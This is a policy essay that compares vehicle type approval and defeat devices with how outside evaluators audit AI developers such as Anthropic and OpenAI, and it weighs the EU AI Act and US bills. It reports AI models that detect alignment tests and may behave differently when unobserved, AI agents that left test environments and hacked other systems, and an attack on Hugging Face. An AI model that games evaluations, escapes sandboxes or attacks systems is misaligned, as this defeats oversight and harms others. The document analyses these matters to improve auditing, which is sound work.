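Random tests address the difference between the cases in a protocol and those on the road. American regulators drew this conclusion from the Volkswagen case. In September 2015 the EPA told all manufacturers that it would add checks for defeat devices to its confirmatory tests, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*, and CARB announced enhanced testing of diesel cars. Even unpredictable tests reveal little about customers' cars if the maker has specially prepared the test car.

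A maker that supplies the test car can choose a particularly good one, adjust its sensors or load special software. Testers can prevent this by buying or renting the car anonymously. If the car is connected, they must also keep the purchase secret until the tests are over, because the maker could otherwise send an update to that one car. This secrecy is hard to combine with Euro NCAP's practice of letting the maker's staff attend. An anonymous purchase alone would not have exposed Volkswagen, because every diesel car it sold in the United States contained the cheating software and would have passed in the laboratory.

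The software in customers' cars may also later differ from the version tested, as Volkswagen's 2014 update shows. To catch this, an authority can compare the tested software's digital fingerprint with those from customers' cars some months later and ask the maker to explain any difference.

The fingerprint must cover the stored settings as well as the program. Carmakers adapt Bosch's engine software to each model through these settings, and in 73 of the 406 versions that Contag and colleagues flagged, the settings had switched off every test profile. Two cars could therefore run the same program with the cheat active in only one. For a learned driving stack, the fingerprint would have to include the network's weights. Any maps or settings that the car downloads while driving would need a separate check.

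## What do AI auditors get, and which lessons carry over?

Neither the EU nor the United States requires a company to get a certificate before releasing a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Outside evaluators therefore depend mainly on what the developers agree to show them.

For several years, developers mostly showed AI auditors a model that was nearly ready for release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams try their own methods on early checkpoints (saved copies of a model), according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies.

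### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes Claude, is giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The fullest account of the terms is in Ukrainian, in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

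Anthropic compares this to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison fits the daily work better than the legal position, because a bank cannot make its examiners leave.

In November, METR published an estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. That is roughly 1,100 working hours on a single question, compared with the estimated 1,800 hours covered by RDW's disputed bill to Tesla.

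METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind this conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the narrow categories it announced in October allow. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

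Members of parliament have not seen the evidence either. In a letter of 4 December to the chair of a House of Commons committee, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company continues to assess.

The access still revealed information that was not in Anthropic's public documents. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR also saw, put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR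 agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public statement was not false, and the difference is far smaller than the one between Cruise's crash reports and its video. But small differences matter when there is a threshold, as in a Euro NCAP test, and here the company both set the threshold and wrote the public account of how close it was.

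### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them embedded assessors. Each has its own subject:

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
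| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, some for the public |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, training records and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks, a handful of models, including their raw written reasoning |

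*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers. On paper, this is more than the Dutch authority is publicly known to have received from Tesla. Goodfire's work comes closest to white-box access, because its researchers analyse the model's internal signals.

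The individual agreements are narrower than the list. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the public broadcaster NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) covers both sides.

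Conversations with employees matter because an outsider often does not know which document to ask for. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff involved and decides on any request for further access. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. Transluce calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's. An unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

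Apollo's pilot was in dispute within three weeks. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale think this could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), OpenAI calls Apollo's description a mischaracterisation. The agreement's exact scope is not public, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, Apollo can complain and publish, but it cannot compel OpenAI to provide more access.

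### What the law provides

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that no private assessor has. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). It can order a developer to hand over documents. If the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate risks on a large scale, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

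Under Article 92, the Commission may request access to a model through its ordinary programming interface or by other appropriate technical means, "including source code". The article does not mention weights, but its wording on other technical means is broad enough to support a request for them. The difference between code and weights matters more here than for hand-written software, because a language model's code mostly describes how to train and run the network. An inspector who had the code without the weights could not find out how the model behaves.

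The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several times the most that the US road safety regulator can demand for a related series of violations.

The Commission has barely begun to use these powers. According to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from 4 December, it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month, after both disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Act would not apply to a model during the period when outsiders know least about it.

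In the United States, access still depends on the company's consent. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals before Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to type approval because it would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would do work similar to METR's, but the company could not end it by withdrawing consent.

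### Five comparisons with vehicle approval

| | EU vehicle approval | Assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Law, and no sale without a certificate | The company's consent | Law, but no certificate needed before release |
| Who chooses the tests | The authority, partly from a fixed list | The assessor, within a scope agreed with the company | The Commission or its experts |
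| Who pays | The maker | METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI take no payment, but the companies supply computing | The Act sets no fee for developers |
| What the public sees | The certificate, and whatever the authority decides to release | Reports with redactions | No duty to publish evaluations; trade secrets and source code are protected |
| After an update | The maker judges whether the change affects the approval | No general duty to invite assessors back | The developer keeps its documentation current; the Commission can evaluate again |

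The assessors' main weakness is that they depend on the developer's consent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is correct, although publicly revoking a well-known evaluator's access would be embarrassing. The pressure from that embarrassment is strongest when the public is paying attention, and it doesn't affect a developer that never invited an evaluator.

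The limits on scope resemble a problem in vehicle approval. A carmaker can narrow the authority's tests by declaring a smaller operational design domain, but the car may then drive itself only within that domain. By contrast, if OpenAI limits an assessment to one training run, nothing restricts how it uses its other models.

Auditors who refuse payment avoid the conflict of interest that troubled critics of Europe's technical services, but they can have other ties to the companies they audit. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Mowshowitz finds that Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5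 billion and that Goodfire declined. These ties don't show that any finding was wrong, but they do mean that an unpaid auditor isn't necessarily independent, and independence is harder to check than payment.

Vehicle regulators could learn from AI assessors to be more open about their access to the systems they assess. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain its limits publicly. RDW keeps its file on Tesla closed and has not disclosed whether it asked to inspect the network. It could disclose this without revealing a trade secret.

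Updates complicate the assessment of both AI models and driving systems. A new model may replace the assessed one within months, and the old report then gives only indirect evidence about the new model. METR has tried assessing companies at intervals instead of before each release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Such assessments cover monitoring and internal procedures as well as the models, and procedures probably change more slowly than model weights. The EU rules for driverless vehicles apply the same idea by certifying a maker's safety management for up to three years.

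### Where the analogy breaks down

A carmaker states where its automated driving system works, and the authority tests within those limits. A general-purpose AI model has no such limits. The same model may summarise contracts and run a company's servers, and users keep finding new tasks for it. Nobody can write a logical scenario that covers all these tasks, with a range for each quantity, or say how often each situation will occur.

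But testing a model is cheap. If each question cost one cent, a million questions would cost €10,000. A track team doing 24 runs an afternoon would need more than 41,000 afternoons to do a million. The tester can also repeat a question exactly, without worrying about wind or tyre temperature. Long tasks are more expensive because an agent may work for hours on each one, but the tester can run many copies at once.

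The ease of testing a model does not make up for the missing boundary. By the rule of three, if a model answered a million randomly drawn questions without a failure, that would show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than three times in a million. If people asked it a billion questions a day, that rate would still allow up to 3,000 failures a day. The rule also applies only to questions like those in the sample, so it gives no limit on failures in a task that people start using the model for next month, or under attack by someone searching for wording that makes it fail.

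Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested. In a UK government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend (AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently otherwise.

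Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in one of every 100 situations it classifies as real, and never when it detects a test. If it detects 900 of 1,000 tests, only the other 100 runs are informative, and the model has a 37 per cent chance of completing them without misbehaving. A tester who counted all 1,000 clean runs would then put the failure rate below 0.3 per cent, less than a third of the true rate. If the model had detected none of the tests, it would almost certainly have failed at least one.

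A purely behavioural test can therefore prove that a model misbehaves, but a clean result is much weaker evidence than it would be for a car. As in the Volkswagen case, the model may behave differently under test, though nobody needs to have programmed it to do so. The emissions researchers solved this by measuring cars on ordinary roads. The equivalent for an AI model is to examine records of real use, including use inside the company, which an outsider can obtain only from the developer. Evaluators can also check a model's written reasoning for signs that it detected a possible test, as Transluce's terms allow, though the reasoning may omit some of what influences the model's behaviour. The argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not enough is therefore stronger for these models than for driving systems.

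Approval before sale suits cars because a prototype supervised by test drivers rarely endangers the public, but a general AI model can do damage while its developer is still training it. This year, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

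Theft is also a greater danger with general AI models than with driving systems. A stolen driving network is useful mainly to someone with the same sensors and a similar car, whereas a thief could run a stolen general model on rented computers and train away its safeguards. Every auditor with a copy would be another target. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models. In May, they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information, but considers both incidents near-misses.

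This is a good argument for having auditors work at the developer's premises on the developer's machines, as Transluce does, much as UN rules let inspectors read a carmaker's confidential analyses. But it doesn't justify denying auditors access, because the developers' own systems are not safe either. According to a headline in EconoTimes, the *Financial Times* has reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems are highly vulnerable to state hackers.

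### Should AI regulation copy vehicle approval?

The best reason to copy it is that an approval authority can refuse approval. Volkswagen admitted its cheating only after American regulators had their own measurements and withheld a certificate. Apollo cannot withhold a certificate from OpenAI, but an authority that thought "one part of one model's training" was too little could withhold approval until the company offered more.

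Approval would also cover developers who have never invited an assessor, who may be the ones that most need checking. It would set the same minimum tests for every company. An authority with legal powers would not need to stay on good terms with a developer to keep its access, although RDW's emails to Tesla show that authorities can be accommodating anyway.

The main objection is that nobody yet knows what tests an AI model should have to pass. UN Regulation 157 has a formula for when a car's automated system must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in front of it. But Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She thinks outsiders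 should for now investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge it and standards can develop.

If she is right, a certificate issued today would mostly record the opinion of whoever signed it, but would look to the public like a passed test. Vehicle approval files are customarily kept secret, and doing the same for AI models would be especially harmful. Experts already agree on how to measure braking, so a closed file on a braking system only withholds some results from them. Closing the file on an AI model would keep them from material they might use to work out what to measure.

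Reviews can also be too slow. RDW took more than 18 months to assess Tesla's driver assistance system. METR's central estimate implies that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as it would have made in about two years at its earlier pace, so a model would probably be obsolete by the time a review that long certified it. A faster review would need more experts, and they are scarce. METR, for example, works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which supervises these companies. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

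These objections apply to a certificate for each model, but not to a legal right of access or the power to stop a company, so regulators could copy those parts of vehicle approval now. They could require access as soon as a developer starts using a powerful model internally, let the evaluators choose what to examine, and make the company leave evidence unredacted unless it can show that disclosure would cause a specific harm. Fixed tests could follow as researchers agree on them, much as UN Regulation 157 first covered slow motorway traffic and later allowed speeds up to 130 km/h.

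Of the American proposals, the SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators come closer to this than the MONITOR Act's pre-release approval, because they could see a model while its developer was still training it. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it this month, METR and the other assessors would have to rely on the companies' consent until the middle of 2028.
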